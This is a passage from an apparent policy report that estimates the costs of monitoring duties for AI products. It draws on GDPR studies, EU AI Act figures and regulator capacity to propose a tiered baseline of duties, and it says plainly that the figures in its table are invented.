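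These are large effects, but the study mostly compares the same store before and after the law took effect, so anything else that changed in the store at the time could explain some of the fall. The estimate also leaves out the benefits of privacy, and some of the apps that left may have been among those that treated users' data worst.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and audience measurement firms, more than 27,000 leading websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained share. The overall drop in supplier use and rise in concentration had faded by the end of 2018, but concentration remained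 higher in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

A monitoring duty could increase the systemic risk that lawmakers introduced it to control. If product builders respond to the duty by moving to the largest model developers, because these have the best paperwork, more products will depend on the same few models. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by letting small suppliers use the same short forms and free tests as large ones.

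A comparison with similar firms elsewhere is stronger evidence than a before-and-after study. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng (2024) used data from a large cloud company and found that EU firms reduced data storage by 26% and data processing by 15% relative to comparable US firms. They estimate that the law raised the cost of data by about 20% on average.

The GDPR is an imperfect guide to the cost of monitoring AI products. It restricts the use of personal data, which many apps sold or used for advertising, and it allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. A duty to name a responsible person and report serious faults would not change a company's business model and should cost much less. The GDPR figures are still a reason for caution about imposing heavy duties on every company.

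The law also shows how an exemption for small firms can fail. Its original text excused organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping certain records, unless their use of personal data was risky, sensitive or more than occasional. Almost any business with regular customers or a payroll uses personal data more than occasionally, so the exemption helped few of them.

### Estimates for the AI Act

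Official estimates of the AI Act's costs cover its high-risk rules. In 2021, the European Commission assumed that an average high-risk system would cost €170,000. It estimated that the legal requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 and that checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9% of the system's cost. Organisations that used such a system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

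A firm would pay much more if it had no quality management system, meaning documented procedures for how it designs and checks its products. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it costs about €71,000 a year. The setup cost alone is 19 to 33% of annual revenue for a firm with revenue of €1 million, but at most 0.33% for a firm with revenue of €100 million.

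The Center for Data Innovation used these figures in 2021 to estimate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Researchers from CEPS, the think tank that had led the Commission's study, replied that this misread their work, because the highest costs applied only to high-risk systems at firms without suitable procedures. The maker of the clinic assistant might have such procedures if it already sold medical devices, but a start-up with its first product would not.

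In 2022, the German organisation appliedAI and its partners surveyed 113 European AI start-ups. Between 33% and 50% of them thought their systems would be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, whereas the European Commission had assumed that 5 to 15% of all AI systems would be. Half thought the Act would slow innovation, and 16% were considering moving outside the EU or giving up AI development. Companies that oppose a law have a reason to answer pessimistically, and legislators later narrowed the definition of high risk. But uncertainty about whether the rules apply also costs money, because even a firm with no duties under them may have to pay a lawyer to find that out.

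All these figures are forecasts, and nobody will be able to measure the real costs until the high-risk rules apply.

### What regulators can handle

A regulator needs enough people to use the reports it receives. The AI Office had roughly 125 staff in 2025, and only some worked on enforcing the rules for models. National authorities will supervise most other AI products, and data protection is a discouraging precedent. In 2024, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency published interviews with 70 representatives of data protection authorities across the EU. Many said their authorities had too few staff, and that the number of individual complaints left little time for investigations they started themselves.

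The format of the reports therefore matters as much as the number of firms. Suppose 10,000 firms each file a long risk assessment once a year, and a specialist who works 44 weeks a year needs three weeks to examine each one. The regulator would need about 680 specialists. If each firm instead filed a one-page form that took 15 minutes to check, one or two people could do the work, and software could look for patterns. American medicines regulators receive more than two million side-effect reports a year, too many to study individually, so they also use statistics to decide which ones to investigate.

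A firm can tick every box on a short form and still run a dangerous product. Random checks would make it riskier for firms to give false answers. A regulator that checked 2% of 10,000 firms in depth would examine 200 a year. If each examination took one specialist three weeks, the regulator would need about 14 specialists.

### A small duty for all and larger ones for a few

The baseline below combines these proposals and precedents, and no government has tested it. Every company that sells an AI product or offers one to the public would name a person who can pause it. The company would keep a one-page record of the model and version, the suppliers, the approximate number of users, and the actions the product can take without human approval. It would report serious incidents to the public body or forward them to its supplier. Hobby projects and purely internal tools would be exempt unless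 they made important decisions about people.

Duties would then grow in the steps suggested in the previous section. The numbers of firms and the costs below are invented, and each row adds to the rows before it:

| Who | Added duty | Firms | Added yearly cost per firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every seller of AI products | Responsible person, one-page record, incident reports | 10,000 | €1,000 | €10 million |
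| 100,000 users | File the record twice a year | 1,000 | €5,000 | €5 million |
| 1 million users | Standard tests after growth or major changes | 200 | €50,000 | €10 million |
| 10 million users | Outside audit | 20 | €500,000 | €10 million |

The total is €35 million a year. If all 10,000 firms had to set up a quality management system, the initial cost would be €1.9 billion to €3.3 billion by the Commission's figures. The real numbers could be very different, but the cost would still depend mainly on how many firms had the heavier duties.

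A firm would also move up if its customers could not cope with a failure, if it had a serious incident, or if the regulator found that its product had dangerous capabilities. The clinic assistant's developer might have to run standard tests long before the product reached a million users. A frontier developer would keep its existing duties, which go far beyond this baseline.

Free tools could lower the costs for small firms. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes model-testing software that anyone can use. Ziosi and colleagues describe how the US standards agency NIST supports "use-case profiles", which adapt its general guidance to a sector such as healthcare. A public body could add a set of invented test cases for each common use, so the maker of the clinic assistant would not have to write its own. The public body should keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

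Monitoring AI products must not become a reason to monitor everyone who uses them. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and politics, and a duty to search all conversations for danger would give companies and governments a record of what they said. The Digital Services Act forbids EU countries from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what their users send or store, and a law on AI products could include the same ban. Firms would report counts and descriptions of faults instead of conversations, and would keep the messages around an incident only as long as they were needed for an investigation. These limits would make some misuse harder to find, but the model developer could still use narrow automatic filters for the most dangerous kinds, such as attempts to build biological weapons.

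The baseline could also turn into paperwork that nobody uses. To prevent this, lawmakers could let the duty expire after five years unless the public body can show that comparing reports revealed faults no single firm had noticed.
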